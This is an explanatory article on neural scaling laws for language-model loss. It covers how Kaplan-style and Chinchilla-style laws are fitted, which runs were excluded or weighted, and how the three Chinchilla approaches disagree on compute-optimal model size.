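# Neural scaling laws for language-model loss, and how their fits treat outliers, low-compute runs and individual data points

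## What a loss scaling law says and how it is fitted

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from the resources used to train it. For language models, the formula usually predicts the loss, a measure of average prediction error, from the size of the model, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Two papers became the standard references. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) came mostly from OpenAI. The second, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), is usually called the Chinchilla paper, after the model they trained to test their laws. The two papers contain conflicting recommendations on how large a model to train with a given amount of computation. Part of the later argument has been about which training runs to include when fitting the curve and how to treat runs that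 lie far from it.

### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

The score for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 0.9 scores 0.105, one with probability 0.5 scores 0.693, and one with probability 0.01 scores 4.605. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The average of these scores over a text is the cross-entropy loss. For the three tokens above it is 1.80 nats per token, and most of that comes from the token with probability 0.01. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the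 loss. Here it is about 6, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

Researchers report an average because the loss on a single token depends heavily on the token. Almost any model can easily predict the end of a stock phrase, but a stranger's surname is hard for all of them to predict. The average over a large test set is much more stable. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens for testing. If single-token losses had a standard deviation of 3 nats and were independent of one another, the average over that many tokens would be uncertain by only about 0.0001 nats. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, but it is still small. Here, "aggregate loss" means this average over all the tokens of a test or training set.

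Frontier AI developers still use loss daily. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a metric for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss can forecast the strength of a model after pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text. However, loss values depend on the test text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so a loss of 2.0 on one dataset can't be compared with a loss of 2.0 on another.

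No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If every token were the result of a fair coin toss, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on each token. In general, the cross-entropy is the entropy of the text, which is fixed and equals the loss of a perfect predictor, plus a penalty that shrinks as the model's probabilities approach the true ones.

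### Parameters, tokens and compute

In scaling laws, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and C is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Papers differ on whether N includes the embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left them out.

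The three are tied together by a simple approximation, C = 6ND. Most of a model's work is multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the results, so each parameter costs two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2N for the forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, contains the count for a single layer: 2 operations per parameter to carry the error signal back to the layer's inputs, and another 2 to compute the change in the layer's own parameters. So:

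- forward pass: 2N per token
- backward pass: 2N + 2N = 4N per token
- whole training run: 6N per token, times D tokens, or 6ND

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. D counts tokens processed, so it equals the dataset size only when training uses each token once.

The approximation omits the compute used by attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, this compute is n/(12d) times the forward pass's 2N, where n is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width. With a context of 1,024 and a width of 4,096, the omission is 2%. With a context of 131,072 at the same width, attention would use 2.7 times as much compute as everything the formula counts. The approximation seems harmless for the shorter contexts of most scaling studies.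 *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers that also includes new fits, found that using 6ND instead of a fuller count had no visible effect.

### Power laws, with and without a constant

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If loss follows L = A / C^α, then ten times the compute divides the loss by 10^α, whether the starting point is a tiny run or a huge one. The power α is called the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

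log L = log A − α log C,

which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. This is why scaling-law plots so often show straight lines.

A pure power law falls towards zero, and the loss on real text cannot. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws all the same. They saw no bend in their data, though they noted that the trend had to flatten eventually. The usual repair is to add a constant E, the irreducible loss:

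L = E + A / C^α.

Now only the part of the loss above E follows a power law, so the line for the total loss bends. Suppose, for example, that the floor E is 1.5 nats, the loss at 10¹⁸ FLOPs is 2 nats above it, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess (an exponent of 0.15).

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Straight line through the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
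| 10¹⁸ | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10²² | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.28 |

A straight line drawn through only the two lower-compute runs on log-log axes gives a loss of 1.28 at 10²⁴ FLOPs. No model could reach that loss, because it is below the floor. The line's slope gives an exponent of 0.073, less than half the true 0.15. The same thing happens with real data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the constant can easily make an exponent look less than half its proper size.

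Other curves also flatten out, so the choice of a power law needs evidence. Barkeshli and colleagues compared it with an exponential decay towards a constant, using small transformers (the standard design for language models) trained on text and on artificial sequences. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times lower for loss against dataset size and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times lower for loss against model size. This is good evidence about the curve's shape within the range they measured, but weaker evidence about E, the height of the curve at a scale nobody has trained at. The fitted E is the constant that makes the chosen formula pass closest to the runs, and it may differ from the entropy of the text.

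Many laws treat model size and data separately. The most common form, from the Chinchilla paper, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where the second term stands for the error due to a finite model and the third for the error due to finite data. Since 6ND fixes the cost, such a formula also implies a best way to split a budget between the two.

### Fitting a curve to runs

A scaling law is fitted to a set of runs. Each run is one training of one model and yields a loss at a known scale. Fitting means choosing the formula's unknown numbers, such as E, A and α, so that the curve passes as close to the runs as possible. A run's residual is the difference between its predicted and observed loss. A penalty function assigns a penalty to each residual, and the best fit has the lowest total penalty. Least squares, a simple and very common version, uses the square of the residual as the penalty.

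We can fit a pure power law to four invented runs from the curve in the last example, with losses rounded to two decimals. Each residual here is the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the observed loss.

| Run | Compute (FLOPs) | Observed loss | Fitted loss | Log residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁸ | 3.50 | 3.45 | −0.016 |
| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 2.91 | 2.96 | +0.016 |
| 3 | 10²⁰ | 2.50 | 2.54 | +0.015 |
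| 4 | 10²¹ | 2.21 | 2.18 | −0.015 |

The squares of the four residuals add up to 0.0009, and no other straight line gives a smaller sum. For example, a line drawn exactly through runs 1 and 4 misses the middle two by about 0.03 each, which gives a sum of 0.0019.

The straight line fits every run to within 1.6%, but the signs of its residuals are minus, plus, plus, minus. A straight line fitted to a bending curve produces this pattern, whereas random noise would scatter the signs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, recommends inspecting residuals because systematic ones suggest that the formula has left something out. The curve with a floor of 1.5 passes within 0.005 nats of all four runs.

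A penalty on log residuals is the most common choice in the field, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026). A log residual is very nearly a relative error, so a 1% miss counts the same at a loss of 3.5 as at 2.2. With plain residuals, a 1% miss would be larger on the small run, and squaring would enlarge the difference. However, if the noise in the losses is about the same number of nats at every scale, logarithms give extra weight to the runs with low loss. In the table, the same absolute miss is penalized about 2.5 times as heavily in run 4 as in run 1.

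Using log residuals is equivalent to fitting a straight line to the logarithms only for a pure power law. If the formula has an added constant, the logarithms no longer follow a straight line, and a computer has to search for the best values. Li and colleagues found that straight-line fits were very common in the papers they surveyed, and they advise against them.

### Which runs go in, and how much each counts

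Fitting a scaling law requires choosing which runs to include and how much weight to give each, even if the paper doesn't discuss these choices. They matter because researchers fit scaling laws to small runs to plan large ones, which they may be able to afford only once. Using a fit beyond the largest run included in it is called extrapolation, and it can turn a small change in the fit into a large change in the plan.

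Extending the straight-line fit to the four runs above to 10²⁴ FLOPs gives a loss of 1.38. Halving the weight of the cheapest run raises the forecast to 1.39, and dropping that run (giving it a weight of zero) raises it to 1.46. The true value is 1.75. Dropping the cheapest run helps in this case because the remaining runs lie on a flatter part of the curve.

When the formula is right, dropping the low-compute run can make the fit less reliable. Although that run is far from the scale that matters, it provides much of the information about how the curve bends. A curve with a constant term has three unknowns, so three runs determine it exactly and leave no residuals to reveal a mistake. Fitting it to runs 2, 3 and 4 gives a floor of 1.51, close to the true value. But if the loss for run 4 had been 2.23 instead of 2.21, a difference of less than 1%, the estimated floor would have been 1.71.

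The choice of penalty also affects how much each run counts, though less visibly. Squaring the residuals lets one bad run pull the curve towards it, because a residual ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to the total penalty. Using absolute values gives outliers less influence, and the Huber loss, which the Chinchilla paper used, is a compromise between the two.

Papers differ considerably in how they fit scaling laws. Among the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, some dropped their smallest models, some ignored measurements from early in training, and one removed runs that had done badly because the model was too large or had repeated its data too often. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50 per fit, and only 28 of the 51 described how they fitted the curve. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling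 law stays accurate.

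## The Kaplan training runs and the small runs left out of the fits

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They kept a page only if the link had a Reddit score of at least 3, as a rough sign that readers found it interesting or useful. The collection contains about 23 billion tokens.

The models were transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and the datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, where each step is one update of the model's parameters. Each step used a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens. A run of this length processed 131 billion tokens, so a run on the full training set went through it about six times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose during a warmup of 3,000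 steps and then fell gradually to zero.

The number of non-embedding parameters in these models, N, is roughly 12 × layers × width². When Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape and held N fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent, so their laws describe a model by N alone. For example, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

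### One resource at a time

The three basic laws each cover a case in which a single resource limits the loss.

| Limiting resource | Fitted law | Change in loss when the resource doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | −5.1% |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | −6.4% |
| Compute | L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C_min)^0.050 | −3.4% |

For the model-size law, Kaplan et al. trained models on the full dataset until more training barely lowered the loss. For the data law, they trained a model with 36 layers and a width of 1,280 on subsets of the text and stopped when the test loss no longer fell. The compute law describes the loss of the best model size at each compute budget. C_min is a corrected measure of compute, explained below.

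Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.949. The law gives a loss of 2.38 nats at 1 billion parameters and 2.25 at 2 billion. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,100 times as large. The large constants in the formulas depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

### Two joint formulas

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula in which model size and data vary together:

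L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D,

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. They chose this form on three principles. A change of tokenizer should only rescale the loss. With unlimited data the formula should reduce to the law for N, and with an unlimited model to the law for D. Finally, the extra loss from limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is very large, as a sampling error would. They considered this last principle more speculative than the others, and it is the reason why N and D play different roles in the formula.

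The data exponent is 0.103 in the joint fit and 0.095 in the separate law, and the joint fit's D_c is a third as large. For a model of unlimited size and a billion tokens, the joint fit gives a loss of 2.74 and the separate law gives 2.82. The constants can therefore differ substantially while the predicted loss changes by less than 3%.

In Kaplan's formula, extra data lowers the loss more for larger models, whereas in the Chinchilla paper's additive formula it lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. Under Kaplan's formula, going from 1 billion to 2 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.15 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters, but by only 0.03 nats for one with 10 million.

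Newer data favour some link between the effects of model size (N) and data (D). In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the additive formula to two large grids of runs and found that its errors were largest where model size and data were most out of balance. They then raised the sum of the model-size and data terms to a fitted power, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done. On one grid, this cut the average error from 1.48% to 0.47% for models larger than those in the fit. However, they kept a constant for irreducible loss and did not test Kaplan's formula, so their result supports the link more than Kaplan's formula as a whole.

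The other joint formula describes the loss during training, when data is plentiful:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S_min)^α_S,

with α_N = 0.077, α_S = 0.76, N_c = 6.5 × 10¹³ and S_c = 2,100. S_min is the number of steps the run would have needed with very large batches. The first term is the loss after unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the first term is 2.35 nats. The second is 0.31 after 10,000 such steps and 0.05 after 100,000.

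### Correcting compute for batch size

A fixed batch size is inefficient for part of almost any run. Each step relies on an estimate, made from one batch, of how to change the parameters. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. With a very large batch the estimate is already good, so doubling it mostly wastes compute. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, called the turning point the critical batch size and tied it to a simple trade-off. If a run takes S steps and processes E tokens to reach a given loss, then

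(S / S_min − 1)(E / E_min − 1) = 1,

where S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min, and a run at that size needs twice the minimum of both.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size for their models was about 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens, so it grows as the loss falls. They then estimated the compute that each run would have needed with very small batches:

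C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit),

where B is the batch size used and B_crit is the critical one. At a loss of 4, the critical size is about 270,000 tokens, half the standard batch, and C_min is only 34% of the compute actually used. At a loss of 2.5 it is about 2.5 million tokens, and C_min is 83% of the compute used. High losses come mostly from low-compute runs, so the correction moves those runs furthest to the left on a plot of loss against compute. This flattens the line: the exponent was 0.057 before the correction and 0.050 after it.

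The correction assumes that the critical batch size depends only on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues checked this on models of two sizes and were not especially confident in their formula far outside the range they had explored. The formula implies that a larger model trained on the same data should have a larger critical batch size, because it reaches a lower loss. However, *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size hardly changed with model size and grew mainly with the amount of data.

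### How model size came to grow as C^0.73

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the best model size in two ways. In the direct method, they used the learning curves of all the models to find which model had the lowest loss at each value of C_min, then fit a power law to the sizes of those models. They found that the best N grows as C_min^0.73, so ten times as much compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data.

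They also derived the exponent from the formula for L(N, S). With compute fixed, a larger model leaves fewer steps, so one term falls as the other rises. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best point to stop is where the extra loss from unfinished training equals α_N/α_S, or about 10%, of the loss the model would eventually reach. That fraction is the same at every scale, so each ingredient of compute follows its own power of the loss:

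- N grows as L^(−1/0.077), or L^−13.0
- batch size grows as L^(−1/0.21), or L^−4.8
- steps grow as L^(−1/0.76), or L^−1.3

Lowering the loss by 1% thus takes about 14% more parameters, 5% larger batches and 1% more steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so it grows as L^−19.1, and model size grows as compute to the power 13.0/19.1, or 0.68. The paper gives 0.71 for this exponent, but its rounded values produce 0.68. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the gap between 0.68 and 0.73 changes the recommended model size by about 40%. The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they use largely the same learning curves, so their agreement is only weak evidence that those curves were typical.

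The best size is also hard to locate. By Kaplan et al.'s formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A small systematic error in the losses can therefore move the apparent optimum a long way.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates the allocation in FLOPs as N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. These formulas give the following plans.

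| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 3.3 billion | 67 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 0.12 |

Only the top row lies within the range of model sizes that Kaplan et al. trained. Later work found that their allocation gives too much of the compute to model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used simulated runs to show that part of the reason is the omission of embedding parameters, which distorts the trend among small models.

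### What the fits leave out

The choices about small or awkward runs are scattered through the main text, the figure captions and the appendices.

| Fit | Runs, steps or quantities | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| L(N) and L(C_min) | Models with one layer | Left out |
| L(N) | The largest models, if not fully trained | Left out |
| L(N, S) | Unstable runs, and runs without the Adam optimizer | Left out |
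| L(N, S) | Steps during warmup | Left out |
| L(N, S) | Early steps after warmup | Kept, with a poor fit |
| L(N, D) | Runs on about 2 × 10⁷ tokens | Poor fit; not stated whether kept |
| All fits using N | Embedding parameters | Not counted |
| All fits using compute | Compute for embeddings and for comparing tokens in attention | Not counted |

The one-layer models are outliers because the best model changes from one layer to two at about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which puts a visible bump in the curve that a power law cannot fit. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that including these models and the incompletely trained large ones changes the fitted values only marginally, but they did not print the alternative values. Without them, it is hard to judge how much the change matters, since the exponents feed into extrapolations over many orders of magnitude.

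The learning-curve fit excludes the 3,000 warmup steps, which make up 1.2% of a standard run, but includes all later steps, even early ones where the formula fits poorly. Most runs updated their parameters with Adam, but models above 1 billion parameters used Adafactor because of memory limits, so the fit also excludes the largest models.

The runs on about 2 × 10⁷ tokens used 1/1,024 of the full dataset. One pass through this text takes only 40 steps, and the models soon began to overfit, improving on the training text while getting worse on the test text. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that such tiny datasets might be a different regime and acknowledged that they had not studied it thoroughly.

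Leaving out embedding parameters lowers N by a much larger proportion for small models than for large ones, though it removes no runs. A one-layer model of width 8 has 768 parameters by the formula above, the size of the smallest model in the study. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its embedding table would add another 402,000. For the model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table would add about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out because the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on N when they were counted, whereas models of different depths fell on a single line without them.

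The compute estimate is also less accurate for small models because it omits attention. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the omitted compute in a forward pass equals 5% of the counted compute at a width of 1,600 and 67% at a width of 128. Kaplan and colleagues justified the omission by noting that most of their models were much wider than 85, the width at which the omitted and counted compute are equal. However, the narrowest models used far more compute than the plot shows.

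Random variation is a smaller problem. Kaplan et al. estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 nats between random seeds, and by 0.05 between runs in their tests of learning-rate schedules on a 3-million-parameter model. At 1 billion parameters, the model-size law predicts that about 12% more parameters would lower the loss by 0.02 nats. A difference of that size hardly matters for a trend over six orders of magnitude, but it could matter when picking the best of several models with nearly equal losses. Experiments on larger models suggested that the variation is about the same number of nats at every model size. In that case, log residuals give extra weight to low-loss runs.

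### No stated penalty or weighting

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" does not state which penalty its fits minimized, whether the residuals were logarithmic or how much weight each run had. Its appendix on fit details says only that power laws fitted much better than alternatives such as logarithms. The paper does not mention the Huber loss, so it is not the source of that method.

Li and colleagues' survey lists the fitting method, the penalty and the starting values as unspecified, and records no released code, model checkpoints or loss values. Outsiders therefore can't refit the curves with the one-layer models included. The starting values may also matter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports 900 fits of Kaplan's formula for L(N, D). In 183 of them, N_c and D_c stayed almost exactly at their starting values and only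 the exponents changed.

### Laws without a floor

None of these laws has a constant for irreducible loss, so they must fail at some scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that the laws would contradict one another well before the predicted loss came close to zero. Under their allocation of compute, data grows only as about C^0.26. The data law then has loss falling roughly as C^−0.03, while the compute law has it falling as C^−0.05, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

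The two lines cross at roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. Kaplan and colleagues warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected the laws to fail at or before the crossing, and they conjectured that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of the entropy of text.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) extended the work to images, video and mathematics, and added a constant to the power law as a floor on the loss. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, the fitted floor was 2.64 nats per token. They kept the pure power law for language because they could not meaningfully estimate a floor even with the largest models available. They also proposed an explanation for the contradiction between the compute and data laws. Larger models learn more from a single pass through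 the data, so their learning curves move closer to the limit set by the data law. Once they reach it, the compute curve should bend and follow that limit, and the best balance between model size and data may change.

A pure power law and a curve with a floor can look almost the same over the range that the runs covered. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post, writes both Kaplan's compute law, which has no floor, and the Chinchilla law, which has one, as functions of compute alone. At 10²¹ FLOPs, Kaplan's law gives a loss of 2.35 nats and the Chinchilla law gives 2.34. At 10²⁴ they give 1.67 and 1.91, and at 10³⁰, 0.83 and 1.72. The Kaplan and Chinchilla papers used different text, so the shapes of the curves are more comparable than the exact losses.

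## The Chinchilla training runs and three ways of fitting them

By the end of 2021, developers were using extra compute mostly to train larger models, as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended based on their scaling laws. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues presented DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was also trained on 300 billion tokens. In the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked whether training a smaller model on more text would have been a better use of Gopher's compute.

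### Over 400 runs with matched schedules

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code, which contains about 2.35 trillion tokens. No run used that much text, so the models were nearly always predicting passages they had not seen. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore use the training loss, smoothed over neighbouring steps, to estimate the test loss.

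Hoffmann and colleagues trained larger models than Kaplan's. Of the 50 model configurations listed in their paper, 34 have more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million. They also included embeddings in N, and embeddings and attention in the compute. For models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their full compute count is 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND.

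The printed parameter counts are not entirely clear. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated them from the listed widths and layer counts with a standard formula and got values 3.6% to 15.2% lower than the printed ones. Refitting the law with these values hardly changed the results.

The biggest design change was to the learning-rate schedule. In each run, the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. A model stopped partway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate, and its loss is worse than if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues tested schedules from 1 to 5 times the length of training and found that loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than training. They therefore trained each model size several times, with schedules of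 different lengths.

Kaplan and colleagues used losses measured partway through runs whose learning-rate schedules covered about 130 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this makes short training look less effective than it is, and so favours large models trained on little data.

### Approach 1: the lowest training curve at each compute value

Approach 1 resembles the direct method of Kaplan and colleagues but uses several schedule lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues trained model sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each with four schedules, the longest 16 times as long as the shortest. They then smoothed and interpolated each training curve to get the run's loss at any compute value it had passed through.

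They then took 1,500 compute values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each one they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size N and the number of tokens D it had processed so far. They fitted power laws to these points, with N growing as C^a and D as C^b, and got a = 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) and b = 0.50 (0.501 to 0.512). The ranges here and below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the data.

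The fit uses only the run with the lowest loss at each compute value. A run that went badly therefore has no effect, and neither does one that is a close second everywhere. A run whose loss is low by chance is more of a problem, because it can have the lowest loss over a wide range of compute values.

Approach 1 also discards most of each run it selects from, since all the selected points fell within the last 15% of training, when the learning rate was nearly at its minimum. The 1,500 points come from far fewer runs, so neighbouring points often lie on the same loss curve. If the refits resampled points rather than whole runs, the stated ranges are too narrow.

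### Approach 2: a parabola at each of nine budgets

In Approach 2, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, at each of nine fixed compute budgets: 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 6 × 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰, 6 × 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Larger models trained on fewer tokens to stay within the budget, and each model's learning-rate schedule ended at its last training token.

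Plotting final loss against model size at one budget gives an IsoFLOP profile, a curve along which compute is constant. It is shaped like a valley. Models on the left are too small, and models on the right have seen too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each valley,

L = p (log N)² + q log N + r,

which has its minimum at log N = −q / (2p). A power law through the nine minima then gives the exponents.

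For example, the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in Approach 3 gives losses of 2.314, 2.298 and 2.352 for models with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters trained with 10²¹ FLOPs. The parabola through these three points has its minimum at 2.2 billion parameters, within 1% of the formula's optimum. If the smallest model's loss were 0.01 nats higher, the minimum would move to 2.5 billion. Training more models at each budget makes the estimate less sensitive to any one model's loss.

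The exponents were a = 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) and b = 0.51 (0.483 to 0.529). Hoffmann and colleagues also used four budgets on two other datasets and found a = 0.50 for C4, a collection of web text, and a = 0.53 for code from GitHub.

Approach 2 uses only the final loss of each run. This leaves fewer data points than Approach 1, but Hoffmann and colleagues say they are more representative of fully trained models. Only the position of each valley affects the exponents, not its depth. Each budget supplies one minimum, so the smallest budget counts as much as the largest in the power-law fit. Eight of the nine budgets are at or below 10²¹ FLOPs, and Gopher's budget is 192 times the largest of the nine. When the power law is extrapolated that far, the two ends of the range for the exponent *a* give model sizes that differ by 46%.

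This method became widely used. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the method's users, but also finds that the parabolas can bias the result even when the data has no noise. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) combines Approaches 1 and 2 and confines each parabola's minimum to the range of model sizes trained. Without such a limit, a parabola fitted to runs on only one side of the minimum could put the best size far from any run.

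### Approach 3: one formula for every final loss

For Approach 3, Hoffmann and colleagues pooled the final losses from the runs of the other two approaches and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Rosenfeld and colleagues had already proposed this sum of two power laws and a constant in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). They pointed out that it fails for very small models or datasets, where the error should level off at that of random guessing, and added a correction that the Chinchilla formula lacks.

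Hoffmann and colleagues justified the formula by comparing three predictors. One is the perfect predictor, f*. Another, f_N, is the best transformer that N parameters allow. The last, f_N,D, is the model that training actually produces after one pass through D tokens. The loss of the trained model can be written as

L(f_N,D) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_N,D) − L(f_N)].

This is always true because the added and subtracted losses cancel. The first part is E. The extra loss in the first bracket is A / N^α, and the extra loss in the second, from limited data and training steps, is B / D^β.

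Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that both extra losses follow power laws and that the loss from limited training doesn't depend on model size. The second assumption is not obvious, since f_N,D and f_N both have N parameters. They based it on theoretical results in which the speed of this kind of training doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Videau and colleagues found a link between model size and data, which is evidence against the second assumption.

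Theory also suggests values for the exponents. For simple networks with two layers, the model-size term should shrink as 1/N^0.5, and the data term can shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5. The fit gave lower values for both:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

By design, the fit excludes no runs, but it does leave out losses from the middle of training. Even a badly unbalanced run is useful. For example, a large model trained on very little text gives information about the data term. However, the Huber penalty on log residuals limits the influence of such a run if it lies far from the fitted curve.

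### Deriving the best model size and amount of data

The fitted formula gives the best split of a budget directly. With C = 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C / (6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A N^−α + B (6N / C)^β.

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

α A / N^α = β B / D^β.

At the optimum, then, the model-size term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent. At that point a 1% larger model lowers the loss by exactly as much as the matching 1% cut in data raises it. Substituting D = C / (6N) and solving for N gives

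N = G (C / 6)^a and D = (1 / G) (C / 6)^b,

where

- G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β))
- a = β / (α + β)
- b = α / (α + β).

The irreducible loss E doesn't affect the best split of compute between model size and data, because it is the same for every split. How fast each should grow with compute depends only on α and β. If α and β are equal, model size and data both grow as the square root of compute. If α is larger, the model-size term shrinks faster as models grow, so data should grow faster than model size.

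In the Chinchilla fit, α is larger than β. The published exponents are a = 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) and b = 0.54 (0.542 to 0.543). In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the implausibly narrow ranges to an optimiser that had stopped too early. They also found less rounded values, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source file. With these values, G is 1.30, and the compute-optimal model for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs has 40 billion parameters and is trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. With the rounded exponents, it would have 32 billion parameters.

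### Where the three approaches part ways

At Gopher's budget, Approach 1 projected a best model size of 67 billion parameters with 1.5 trillion tokens, and Approach 2 projected 63 billion with 1.4 trillion. Approach 3 projected a much smaller model, with 40 billion parameters. All three are far below Gopher's 280 billion, but the gap between the projections widens with scale, as the paper's recommended amounts of data show.

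| Parameters | Tokens, Approach 1 | Tokens, Approach 2 | Tokens, Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

Approach 1 gives a ratio close to 20 tokens per parameter throughout, which is the source of the Chinchilla rule of thumb. Under Approach 3, the ratio rises from 23 to 94. The stated range for Approach 3 doesn't overlap with the ranges for the other two approaches, so the disagreement is more than noise by the paper's error estimates.

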